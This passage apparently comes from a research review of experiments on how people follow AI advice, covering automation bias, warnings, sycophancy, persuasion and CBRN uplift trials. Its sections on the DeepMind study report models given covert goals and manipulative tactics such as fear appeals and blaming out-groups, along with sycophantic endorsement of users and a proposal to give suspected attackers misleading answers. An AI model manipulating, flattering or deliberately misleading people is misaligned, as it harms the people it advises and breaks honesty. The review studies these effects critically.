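Training with AI from the start may have a different effect. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with AI performed better in later colonoscopies than those who trained conventionally. The study looked back at the records of only six doctors, so individual talent could explain the difference. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2026) reports that there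 is still little evidence on whether such systems improve or erode skill over time.

People can also adopt an adviser's mistakes much faster than they lose a skill. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked people to diagnose an invented disease by judging whether a tissue sample contained more dark cells or more light ones. A simulated AI gave correct advice on 50 of 60 samples but was always wrong about one mixture of cells. The researchers then switched it off. In their third experiment, which took about 13 minutes, people who had used the AI without a warning about errors misjudged 24% of later samples with that mixture, compared with 6% for people who had never used it.

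These effects make it harder to calculate whether an AI system adds harm, because the calculation compares people using the AI with people working alone. In the earlier example, people without AI acted wrongly in 0.1% of cases, and the AI added harm if it wrongly recommended action more than 0.27% of the time. If long use raised the unaided rate to 0.15% and nothing else changed, that threshold would rise to about 0.43%. The AI would seem acceptable at a higher error rate only because it had made people worse at deciding without it. Testers should measure unaided performance before an organisation introduces a system, and keep that figure as the baseline.

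### Warning people about errors

Vicente and Matute tested whether warnings protect people. In their first experiment, 175 students used the simulated AI. Some had read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong, some that 80% were correct, and some nothing about its accuracy. On the samples where the AI was wrong, the first group made errors 13% of the time, the second 20% and the third 29%. Only the first and third groups differed significantly from each other, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted task.

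The second experiment, with 198 people online, tested a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. People who read it made errors on about 17% of the samples with wrong advice, compared with about 30% for those who didn't. But when Vicente and Matute repeated the test with 243 people, the same warning made almost no difference while the AI was on. The error rates were 32% with the warning and 35% without it, compared with 4% for people working alone.

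Knowing how often the AI failed was evidently not enough to stop people from following its wrong advice. In the third experiment, more than 80% of those who had used the AI said they had noticed errors, and on average they put its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 16.7%. In the first experiment, the uninformed group estimated the error rate most accurately but made the most mistakes. The students in Skitka's flight simulator also followed an aid they knew was fallible.

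After the researchers switched the AI off, warned participants made errors on 15% of the relevant samples, compared with 24% for unwarned participants. The researchers conclude that the warning helped, because the warned group no longer differed significantly from people who had never used the AI, while the unwarned group did. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so this is weak evidence that the warning prevented people from adopting the AI's mistakes.

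The task was too easy to show whether warnings make people reject good advice. Warnings did not increase errors on the samples where the AI was right, but someone who ignored all its advice would still have classified most samples correctly. Researchers need to test warnings on a task where good advice improves people's answers.

### Changing how the advice looks

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, used harder tasks. They asked 400 people to answer two logic questions from a law school admission test and estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Participants answered, read advice from GPT-4o that could be good or bad, and answered again. The researchers compared unaltered advice with three alternatives:

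- A disclaimer asked people to verify the information.
- Red and pink highlighting marked words that the model had been less certain of when it generated them.
- An implicit answer gave the reasoning but left people to work out what it recommended.

When the advice on the logic questions differed from their own answer, participants followed it at these rates:

| Form of the advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
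|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 66% | 56% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| Uncertainty highlighting | 52% | 38% |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% |

With highlighting, people followed wrong advice less often by 18 percentage points and right advice less often by 14, so it mostly made people follow less advice of any kind. With the implicit answer, the balance between these two reductions was somewhat better on the logic questions but not on the jars, where the share of people who moved at all towards unhelpful advice fell from 85% to 57% and the share who moved towards helpful advice fell from 91% to 67%.

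Only the disclaimer significantly improved the balance between following right and wrong advice, and only on the logic questions. That result is fragile because each rate is based on roughly 100 answers or fewer, and the researchers ran many comparisons without correcting for the greater chance of a false positive. None of the three changes significantly improved the accuracy of people's final answers. People could earn at most 26 cents for accuracy. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer they see every day.

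Explanations have no better record of helping people judge advice, although they are often proposed for this purpose. Haduong and Smith repeated their experiment with 76 people and highlighted the words behind the AI's verdict. In this version, people whose bonus depended on their answers were worse at resisting wrong advice than people on flat pay, and the difference was statistically significant when little money was at stake. The researchers think the explanations were too persuasive, although a direct statistical test did not find that they changed reliance. Vicente and Matute cite a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues that pooled many experiments and found no significant effect of explanations on how well people and AI perform together.

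### Several AI advisers

People traditionally seek a second opinion to guard against a bad adviser. Tsuchiya and Baba gave people advice from one, three or five AI systems, each right 70% of the time, on whether someone earned over $50,000, would reoffend, or would want a second date. With three advisers instead of one, people's accuracy rose from about 71% to 74% on the income questions and from about 64% to 68% on the dating questions. Five advisers did not improve accuracy further. Giving the advisers faces, names and a conversational tone did not change accuracy or how much people relied on them.

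People who had started with the right answer usually abandoned it when all three advisers were wrong, keeping it only 21% to 42% of the time, depending on the question. When one of the three dissented, they kept it 60% to 75% of the time. But dissent also made people less willing to accept a correct majority's answer. They switched to it 31% to 46% of the time, compared with 54% to 90% when the advisers were unanimous.

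On the reoffending questions, people followed unanimous advice 54% of the time when it was right and 58% when it was wrong. With one dissenter, they followed the majority 31% of the time when it was right and 25% when it was wrong. The dissent made people follow the majority much less, but they were not good at telling whether the advice was right in either case.

The researchers did not assign dissent at random. The advisers tended to disagree on harder cases, where their majority was less accurate, so it often made sense to become more cautious when they disagreed. An organisation could get the same benefit from a panel only if its advisers make different mistakes, which copies of one model do not.

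### When following less advice is worth the cost

A protection that makes people reject good advice along with bad can still be worthwhile if acting on bad advice is much worse than ignoring good advice. Its value depends on four quantities:

- *w* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, among those that conflict with the person's own answer.
- *a* is how much the protection reduces the following of wrong advice.
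- *b* is how much it reduces the following of right advice.
- *L* is the harm from following one wrong recommendation, divided by the harm from rejecting one right recommendation.

The protection does more good than harm when *waL* > (1 − *w*)*b*, or equivalently:

protection helps when *L* > (1 − *w*)*b* / (*wa*)

For the uncertainty highlighting on the logic questions, *a* is 18 percentage points and *b* is 14. If half the conflicting recommendations are wrong, the highlighting helps when *L* is above about 0.8, which includes the case where both mistakes are equally harmful. If only 5% are wrong, *L* has to be above about 15. An experiment that plants errors in half its advice can therefore make a protection look useful even though it would do harm with an accurate system.

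If that one fragile result holds up, the disclaimer would help at any value of *L*, because people followed more right advice and less wrong advice with it. Some evidence also supports telling people the AI's error rate, but it comes only from a task that people could do without help. For highlighting, implicit answers and dissenting advisers, the evidence mostly shows people following less advice. The same may be true of seeing an AI system fail in training, as in Burga's nuclear experiment.

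For advice to launch a nuclear strike, *L* could easily be far above 15, so even a crude protection might be justified. But when a system correctly advises holding fire, in a case like that of the *Vincennes*, a warning that teaches the crew to doubt it makes them more likely to shoot. Designers could attach warnings only to recommendations for irreversible action, but none of these experiments tested whether people would then trust the other recommendations as much as before.

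## Conversations with AI that change what people choose

In most of the experiments described so far, people received one recommendation and then decided. A conversation gives an adviser more chances to influence them. If a user objects that a plan is too risky, a chatbot can answer the objection, try another argument or back down. Users also shape the advice through what they mention and ask. In the medical chatbot trial, for example, many people left out details that the model needed.

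When researchers test one-off advice, they can write every word themselves and put errors wherever they want. In live conversations, no two participants read the same text, so researchers usually vary the model's instructions and randomly assign people to the different versions. They can then measure how the instructions affected people's choices, but it is harder to tell which part of a conversation influenced those choices.

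Researchers also have to decide which effect to measure. If a chatbot tries to win someone's support for a proposed law, they could ask whether the person now thinks the law is a good idea or intends to sign a petition for it. They could ask a few weeks later whether the person signed one. Or they could offer the person a chance to give up money for the cause on the spot. People can agree without giving anything up, they often fail to do what they intend, and they may misremember or lie about what they did. Giving up money is a real choice, although the sums in experiments are small. An AI system may affect one of these outcomes and not the others, so evidence that it changes beliefs is only weak evidence that it changes what people do.

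### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) measured both beliefs and choices. They ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people, covering public policy, finance and health in each of the UK, the US and India.

Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. Depending on the study, the question was whether they supported a policy such as police use of live facial recognition, how they would divide an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or which of two invented health supplements they preferred. The researchers then assigned them at random to one of three groups:

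- **Explicit steering.** Participants chatted with the model, which had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy, and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics.
- **Covert goal only.** The model had the same kind of hidden goal but no instruction to use those tactics. The researchers told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.
- **Information cards.** This control group read short written arguments and did not talk to an AI.

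The cards also favoured one side, so the study compares a conversation with one-sided reading material. It probably understates how much the AI would sway people compared with no persuasion at all. No participants talked to a neutral AI, so part of the effect could come from a conversation holding people's attention better than cards do.

Afterwards, participants gave their view again. The researchers counted a belief as flipped if the person started on the opposite side of 50 from the goal and crossed over, even if only from 49 to 51. For people who started neutral or already leaned towards the goal, the belief counted as strengthened if it moved at least half the remaining distance, for example from 60 to 80.

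Participants then had two chances to act. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus of about $3. In the finance studies, they could ask to see a financial adviser and stake an extra bonus, $1 in the US, on the investment plan they had just made. In the health studies, they could ask to see a health adviser and give up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. Participants learned only at the end that the charities, funds and supplements did not exist.

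The published counts give these percentages:

| Outcome | Explicit steering | Covert goal only | Information cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief flipped | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: belief strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy: signed petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Policy: donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: belief flipped | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% |
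| Finance: asked to see an adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |
| Finance: staked bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: belief flipped | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: belief strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health: asked to see an adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Health: gave up bonus | 11% | 10% | 10% |

On public policy, both versions of the AI flipped beliefs and gained signatures significantly more often than the cards did, by 14 to 18 percentage points for beliefs and 5 to 7 points for signatures. The effect was smaller for actions that required more commitment. The AI raised donations by less than 3 points compared with the cards, a difference that could be due to chance.

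In finance, by contrast, the AI significantly increased the share of people who staked their bonus, by 8 to 10 percentage points, but not the share who asked to see an adviser. Neither measure clearly indicates manipulation. People could stake the bonus only on their own final plan, which might go against the AI's recommendation, so the increase may partly mean that the conversation made people more confident in whatever they had decided. Someone who distrusted the AI might also ask to see an adviser to check its advice.

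In health, the AI with only a covert goal strengthened beliefs significantly less often than the cards did. The explicitly steered version flipped more beliefs than the cards did, but neither version significantly changed what people did. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other subjects. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safeguards on health topics may have made it less engaging, and that the health cards, presented as reviews by other users, were unusually persuasive.

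They conclude that the AI was most effective in finance. That is true relative to the cards, but the cards were weak in finance, where they strengthened only 17% of beliefs, compared with 47% in policy and 58% in health. The explicitly steered AI strengthened 49% of beliefs in finance, a smaller share than in policy or health. Flipped beliefs are better evidence for the conclusion, because the AI flipped more beliefs in finance than in the other two subjects, even without comparison to the cards.

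Participants in India also differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. These comparisons combine all three groups, including the people who read cards, so they show that the populations responded differently to the tasks, not necessarily that the AI had more influence in one country than another. In policy and health, people in India were more willing to act, although fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. Measuring only beliefs would therefore have given the wrong order of countries for willingness to act.

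### Why more manipulation did not mean more influence

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish between propensity, how often a model uses manipulative tactics, and efficacy, how much those tactics change people's beliefs or actions. To measure propensity, they had another language model search the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, blaming an out-group, and sowing doubt about other sources of information. It detected at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies with explicit steering and in 8.8% of replies with only a covert goal.

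The explicitly steered model used manipulative tactics more than three times as often as the model given only a covert goal, but it changed hardly any more minds on policy, and the difference was not statistically significant. Across all three subjects, explicit steering did significantly better than a covert goal alone on only three of the 12 outcomes, all of them changes in belief.

One likely reason is that some tactics put people off, so a total count combines tactics that work with tactics that backfire. People were less likely to end up agreeing with the model when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it blamed an out-group or cast doubt on other sources. These are only correlations, though, and the researchers did not correct for how many they tested. The model may also have appealed to fear mostly with people who were already resisting it.

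Ordinary argument may also account for most of the persuasive effect. Akbulut and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which the amount of factual information in a model's replies affected how persuasive it was more than personalisation or model size did. Replies that contain no lies can still present only the facts that favour one side, and none of the eight tactics covers that.

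The count of manipulative tactics is also unreliable. The language model used to detect them was about 95% accurate on clear examples, but its labels matched those of human raters on only 57% of a set chosen to include difficult cases. An inaccurate count would predict the effects of manipulation poorly even if manipulation worked well.

A developer who measured only propensity would probably judge the model with just a covert goal to be much safer, although it changed policy views about as often. It did so despite the instruction not to deceive people. Having a goal may also be enough to make a model more manipulative. When the researchers replaced the participants with simulated ones, a model asked only to help with the decision used manipulative tactics in 1.9% of its replies, compared with 22.3% for a model with a covert goal. The second figure is more than twice the rate with real people,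 so simulated users are a poor guide to how often models would manipulate people in practice.

As in the experiment with military cadets and their robot advisers, most of these questions had no right answer, and the researchers chose at random which side the AI would argue for. No participant could lose more than a few dollars. The study measures how much a model can influence people, but not how often it would lead them into a serious mistake.

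### What people say they did

A change of mind at the end of a conversation may not last long enough for the person to act on it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, ran a trial that followed people for longer (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). It randomly assigned 2,302 people in the UK to different kinds of 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies and interests.

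Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice. So did 59.5% of the control group, who had discussed hobbies and received suggestions about them. The difference of 16 percentage points does not measure how many people changed their behaviour because of the AI, since someone who already meant to see a doctor could truthfully report following the chatbot's advice to see one. To find out how many people would have done the same thing anyway, the researchers would have needed a group who considered the same problems without an AI and later reported what they had done.

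The trial also tested whether people were more careful when more was at stake. Among people with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed the advice, the lowest rate for any level of severity. The rate was highest among people with moderately severe problems. The researchers separately rated the stakes of the advice, based on how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming it would be to follow. They found no reliable difference in how often people said they had followed low-stakes and high-stakes advice, and the rate for high-stakes advice was above 60%.

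Luettgau and colleagues are concerned that people do not adjust their reliance on AI advice to the possible consequences. The finding is worrying only if people would also have followed bad advice. The trial could not test this, because only 0.09% of replies were potentially harmful and an automatic filter replaced them before participants saw them. Following mostly sensible advice about a serious problem may be a good decision. The range of stakes was also narrow compared with the decisions this report covers, since the problems were everyday personal ones and only seven people received advice in the highest-stakes category.

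The figures are even less certain because they rely on self-reports. People may misremember what they did, or say what they think the researchers want to hear, as Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge. "Following advice" could mean trying one suggestion once or leaving a job. The paper's rates for each topic, from 64.8% for careers to 73.0% for health, are also all lower than its overall rate of 75.6%. The paper does not explain this, but the two calculations may have included different participants.

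Comparisons within the trial are more informative than the overall rate because everyone answered the same question. When the model had personal details about the participant, the share who reported following its advice rose from 73.6% to 77.7%. The effect was small, but the details came from a short questionnaire, and a chatbot that remembers months of conversations would have much more information about the user. After two to three weeks, well-being was about the same in the group that received advice as in the group that talked about hobbies.

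### An adviser with no side to argue

Researchers can avoid relying on self-reports by attaching real money to the decision. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant, while others decided without a discussion. The sample of 572 includes the human advisers, so only about 420 people made a donation decision.

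The average gift was £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. None of the differences was statistically significant. People who talked to the AI gave an average of £4.60 less than people who got no advice, with a margin of error of about £5.70, so the AI could have reduced donations by about £10 or increased them by about £1. This is weak evidence that the AI had no effect, but better evidence that it did not make people much more generous.

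Participants nevertheless rated the AI as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, so their ratings poorly predicted its influence.

The experiment did not test an AI that was directed to change people's donations, so such an AI might still succeed. The researchers described the lottery to the model and told it to stay on topic, but did not tell it to argue for giving more or less. When the model suggested an amount, the average was £36.7, close to the human advisers' average of £35.9. Maier and colleagues think that the model adapted to what each user wanted. When they asked it the donation question outside a conversation, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. Based on those answers alone, one would have expected it to press people to give everything away.

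The average could also hide effects on individuals. An adviser that encourages generous people to give more and selfish people to give less may affect many decisions without changing the average gift. People's initial preferences strongly predicted their final donations, which could mean that the adviser reinforced those preferences or that people ignored it. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because people in the group without advice never stated an initial preference.

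### Advice that gives people an excuse

In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) tested advice that did push people in a particular direction. They asked 1,817 people to roll a die in private and report the result. Each point was worth 50 pence, so a six earned £3, but only a randomly chosen tenth of participants received this money. The researchers could not tell whether any one person was lying, but honest reports from a large group would average 3.5.

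Before reporting, most participants read a short piece of advice written by either another person or GPT-J, a small and now very old language model. Some of the advice encouraged honesty, and some encouraged reporting a higher number. The control group received no advice.

| Advice (source not revealed) | Average report |
|---|---|
| None | 3.98 |
| AI, encouraging honesty | 4.00 |
| Human, encouraging honesty | 3.92 |
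| AI, encouraging dishonesty | 4.59 |
| Human, encouraging dishonesty | 4.58 |

People lied somewhat even without advice, as 21% reported a six, compared with the 17% expected from honest reports. Advice to lie made them lie more, whether a person or an AI had written it, and 32% reported a six after the AI's dishonest advice. Advice to be honest had no significant effect. Telling people that an AI had written the advice made no difference, and the average report was then 4.61. *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (2021) found the same pattern in an earlier experiment with an even older model, GPT-2. Reports averaged 4.99 after advice to lie, and 4.22 after either advice to be honest or no advice.

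The advice probably worked by giving people an excuse to do something they already found tempting. When asked how justifiable it was to exaggerate the result, people who had read advice to lie gave a rating of about 41 out of 100, compared with 28 for people who had read advice to be honest. But they gave these ratings after making their decision, so some may have been justifying what they had just done.

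This result and the donation experiment are compatible, because the advice in the die-rolling experiment pushed people towards something they wanted, while the AI in the donation experiment had no position to argue for. The experiments also differed in other ways, including their tasks and the die-rolling experiment's use of a single text instead of a conversation. A clean test would repeat the donation experiment with three versions of the same chatbot, one instructed to argue for giving more, one instructed to argue for giving less, and one given no goal.

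The difference between honest and dishonest advice matters for safety testing because people may be much easier to push in one direction than the other, as the drone experiments also suggested. A commander who is reluctant to strike might resist an AI that recommends it, and an eager one might ignore an AI that urges restraint. Tests should therefore record people's preferences before the conversation and include advice both for and against those preferences.

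### An adviser that takes the user's side

An adviser with no goal of its own can still influence someone by endorsing what they already think, a tendency known as sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on its effects, with 2,405 people in the US.

In one of them, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds. Half talked to a sycophantic AI, which endorsed what they had done about as often as leading commercial models do, and the other half talked to a critical one. Those who talked to the sycophantic AI rated themselves as more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by about half a point.

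The other two experiments asked people to imagine being in a conflict and then read a single reply. Their effects were between one and a half and three times as large. Some of this difference may be because the researchers chose conflicts in which most people thought the person was in the wrong. People may also be easier to sway about an imaginary situation than about their own lives, in which case experiments with fictional crises could exaggerate the influence of an AI adviser.

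All these effects are differences between people who talked to an AI that endorsed their behaviour and people who talked to one that criticised it. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. The sycophantic AI may have made people more stubborn, the critical one may have made them more willing to apologise, or both. The results show that the adviser's attitude matters, but they don't measure how much harm sycophancy does compared with having no adviser.

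Most of the outcomes were also intentions and opinions. The closest thing to behaviour was a letter that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. Half of those who talked to the sycophantic AI apologised or admitted fault in the letter, compared with three quarters of those who talked to the critical one. The researchers did not measure whether anyone later repaired a relationship.

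Cheng and colleagues also found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On a set of Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. Maier and colleagues object that Reddit users tend to be argumentative, which would make any other adviser look sycophantic by comparison. Cheng and colleagues report similar results with judgements from paid online workers instead.

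The donation experiment is a fairer comparison because the human and AI advisers had nearly the same instructions and discussed the same decision. The AI openly or implicitly endorsed what the person wanted to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. It never directly challenged anyone, though human advisers did so only 3% of the time. This is good evidence that a recent chatbot is more agreeable than an ordinary person, but the agreement had no measurable effect on average donations.

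People do not seem to protect themselves against this kind of influence. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated the sycophantic replies as better and said they were more likely to use that AI again. Telling them that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but did not significantly reduce its effect on their judgement. A leader who could choose between several AI advisers might therefore come to prefer the one that agreed most often. However, these experiments involved personal disputes and did not test decisions made for an organisation or a government.

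### How Google and the EU treat harmful manipulation

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats harmful manipulation as a kind of misuse, alongside help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The concern is that someone could use a highly manipulative model to cause large-scale harm. For each of these risks, the framework defines a critical capability level, which is the minimum capability a model without safeguards would need to cause severe harm.

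Google runs early-warning tests to check whether a model is approaching that level. If the model crosses an alert threshold, the company assesses the danger more closely and draws up a response. Once a model reaches the critical level, Google can release it only after judging that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. In making that judgement, Google can consider whether other companies already offer equally capable models with few safeguards. The framework does not require this reduction in risk for models that Google uses only internally.

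Google added the manipulation level in September 2025, and Google DeepMind (2026) still described it as exploratory in March 2026. The level concerns models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). The study by Akbulut and colleagues expands on tests that Google ran for the release of Gemini 3 Pro. Other developers now test for the same risk, including xAI, whose *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) lists it among the dangerous capabilities assessed.

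It is difficult to judge large-scale harm from such tests. Suppose a model flips 46% of opposing views on a policy, compared with 31% for one-sided cards. Whether that could cause a disaster depends on how many people the model reaches, how long the change lasts, and whether they act on it. The experiment measured only small actions immediately after the conversation, and found no significant effect on donations.

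European Union rules depend more on the outcome. Akbulut and colleagues explain that Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. They say a voluntary EU code of practice for general-purpose AI also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. Their own definition is broader because it treats any attempt to bypass someone's reasoning as harmful, even if the attempt fails.

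Researchers cannot ethically cause significant harm in an experiment, so they infer it from much smaller effects, such as what people do with a $1 bonus. Counting manipulation attempts is easier, but in the Google study the count did not reliably predict how much people changed. A developer that wants to know whether a model is dangerous therefore has to measure both the attempts and their effects.

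Some ways that conversations can influence people fit poorly into either approach. Google's misuse category assumes that somebody is using the model to cause harm. The framework puts models with harmful goals of their own in a separate category, misalignment, and testing whether a model covertly steers people towards such goals requires other methods. When a sycophantic chatbot encourages a user's bad plan, there may be no malicious user and no hidden goal. Cheng and colleagues call sycophancy an unregulated category of harm and recommend that regulators require tests for it before release. Users probably can't be relied on to report the problem, because participants in the donation experiment gave the lowest ratings for manipulation to the advisers who agreed with them most.

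## Trials of whether AI helps people plan or carry out mass harm

Google's manipulation study tested whether an AI system could change what people believed or chose. An uplift trial assigns everyone the same aim, so it does not test this. Participants plan a fictional attack or attempt harmless laboratory work that requires similar skills. Some can use an AI system, and the rest have only the internet.

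Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, ran one of the largest of these trials for Amazon. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Each participant received a page about an invented attacker's life, radicalisation and motives, and planned an attack from that person's point of view. Such a trial measures what people are able to do with AI. How many people would want to do it is a separate matter, and both affect the danger:

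extra successful attacks = *N* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) + *M* × *p*₁

Here *N* is the number of people who would attempt an attack with or without AI, *M* is the number who attempt one only because AI is available, and *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the chances of success with and without AI. In an invented example, 50 people would try with or without AI, AI raises their chance of success from 0.2% to 0.5%, and another 50 try only because AI is available. The expected number of extra successes is 0.15 from the first group and 0.25 from the second. Even a perfect trial would measure only *p*₁ and *p*₀, not *N* or *M*.

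### When wrong advice protects the public

Unnoticed bad advice endangers people in a hospital or a command post, but it protects the public when the person following it is planning an attack, because the attacker fails or loses time. The break-even calculation for medical advice also applies to uplift trials, but there the public benefits when the advice hinders the attacker more than it helps.

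Novices have difficulty noticing bad advice. For its September 2026 system card, or safety report, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 with experts and non-experts. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward. Some of the model's figures were guesses, and some of its calculations were wrong by a factor of ten or more. In tests of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, experts told Anthropic that it helped most in the areas they knew least about. One expert cautioned that people may fail to recognise errors outside their own field.

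Sycophancy can hinder attackers as well as leaders, because both need an adviser who objects to bad plans. In one of the Mythos Preview trials, graders found that the model had elaborated on participants' unworkable ideas without questioning them.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, argues that people with some training might gain more from AI than complete novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. There is little evidence for this. In the 2026 laboratory trial described below, the benefit of AI did not depend significantly on participants' biology experience. However, the researchers could check this on only one task, and nearly all the participants had very little experience.

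Trusting AI too little can also hurt performance. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a computer-based study, found that novices who deferred more to the models did better, and that the models alone often did better still. But those tasks had known answers that the models were good at finding.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest that plausible but misleading answers might deter attackers better than refusals, since people who are refused know to look elsewhere. They did not test this by giving some participants misleading answers. The policy would also be risky, because a developer could mistake a legitimate researcher for an attacker and mislead them. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that beneficial and harmful uses are often difficult to tell apart.

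### The first planning trials

RAND, an American research organisation, published one of the first randomised trials in 2024. According to Gupta and colleagues, it assigned 15 teams, called red cells, to plan biological attacks using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Experts' ratings of the plans' viability did not differ significantly between the two conditions (p = 0.64). If the models had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur 64% of the time.

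That result is weak evidence of safety. Even if the teams had split evenly, the trial would have had an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if the models made the plans better by about one and a half times the typical spread between teams. The models also dated from summer 2023, so the result is now mostly of historical interest. OpenAI tested GPT-4 in the same period with 50 experts and 50 students and found at most a mild uplift, which was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

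Anthropic's 2025 trial had a different result. Participants who planned the acquisition of a biological weapon scored 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without AI, and 1.70 times as high with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. Gupta and colleagues list 8 to 10 people per condition and no statistical test, so either ratio could be far from the true effect. The ratios also don't show how well participants scored without AI. A rise from 4% of the available points to 10% and a rise from 30% to 76% are both about 2.5-fold, but only the second produces a mostly complete plan.

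### Harder questions, answered on a computer

In a much longer study by Zhang and colleagues, 57 novices worked on eight sets of difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the most involved ones. They could use several leading models from mid-2025 in the AI condition and ordinary internet search in the condition without AI.

Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to a little over 17% with it, making them about three and a half times as accurate. The headline result, that novices with AI were "4.16 times more accurate", exaggerates this change because 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer. The effect is still large, and people with AI did better on seven of the eight sets.

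In the one exception, the group without AI scored slightly higher (58% against 53%). For that set, the researchers gave everyone the scientific paper that described the underlying method, and they suspect this meant participants no longer needed AI to find the right source. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions for human participants, so the comparison is less reliable than the others.

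The 57 participants also provide weaker evidence than their number suggests. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written and multiple-choice questions, which made up six of the eight sets. They alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed order, not a random one. The other 47, who could program, mostly did one task each. Hundreds of answers from the first ten can show that AI helped them, but ten people are a small sample of novices.

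Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, so this does not show that the novices became as capable as experts. The novices with AI were also overconfident, scoring about 45% on average when they said they were 100% confident.

Among participants with AI, 89.6% gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. The researchers treat this as evidence that safeguards barely slow people down. But the figure is based on what participants happened to write, and someone who never asked a question that the model would refuse would also have no difficulty to report. The percentages for participants' behaviour are consistent with a total of 77, more than the 57 people in the study, so they probably count some people more than once.

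### From the screen to the laboratory

People who can answer a question correctly may still be unable to do the work. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience to carry out a common, harmless three-day procedure. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet.

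Three of the five people with AI succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. The paper reports totals of four and three after a second attempt, but it describes only one new success in each group, which would make the totals four and two. Either way, the difference could easily be due to luck. The researchers helped participants who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap, and they concluded that the task was too easy to reveal much uplift.

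The observations are more useful than the counts. An earlier version of the model, which accepted video and audio input, gave volunteers instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. ChatGPT o1 mostly avoided such mistakes, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger trial of this kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They used safe materials to attempt five tasks that together model the work of producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 novices to have the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have the internet with AI tools blocked. The staff who judged the results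 did not know who had used AI.

The main outcome was completion of all three central tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five people without it (6.6%) completed them. On one of these tasks, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, but the difference was not quite statistically significant.

The trial is better evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one. The researchers planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the actual rates were far lower. If AI had raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the improvement. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

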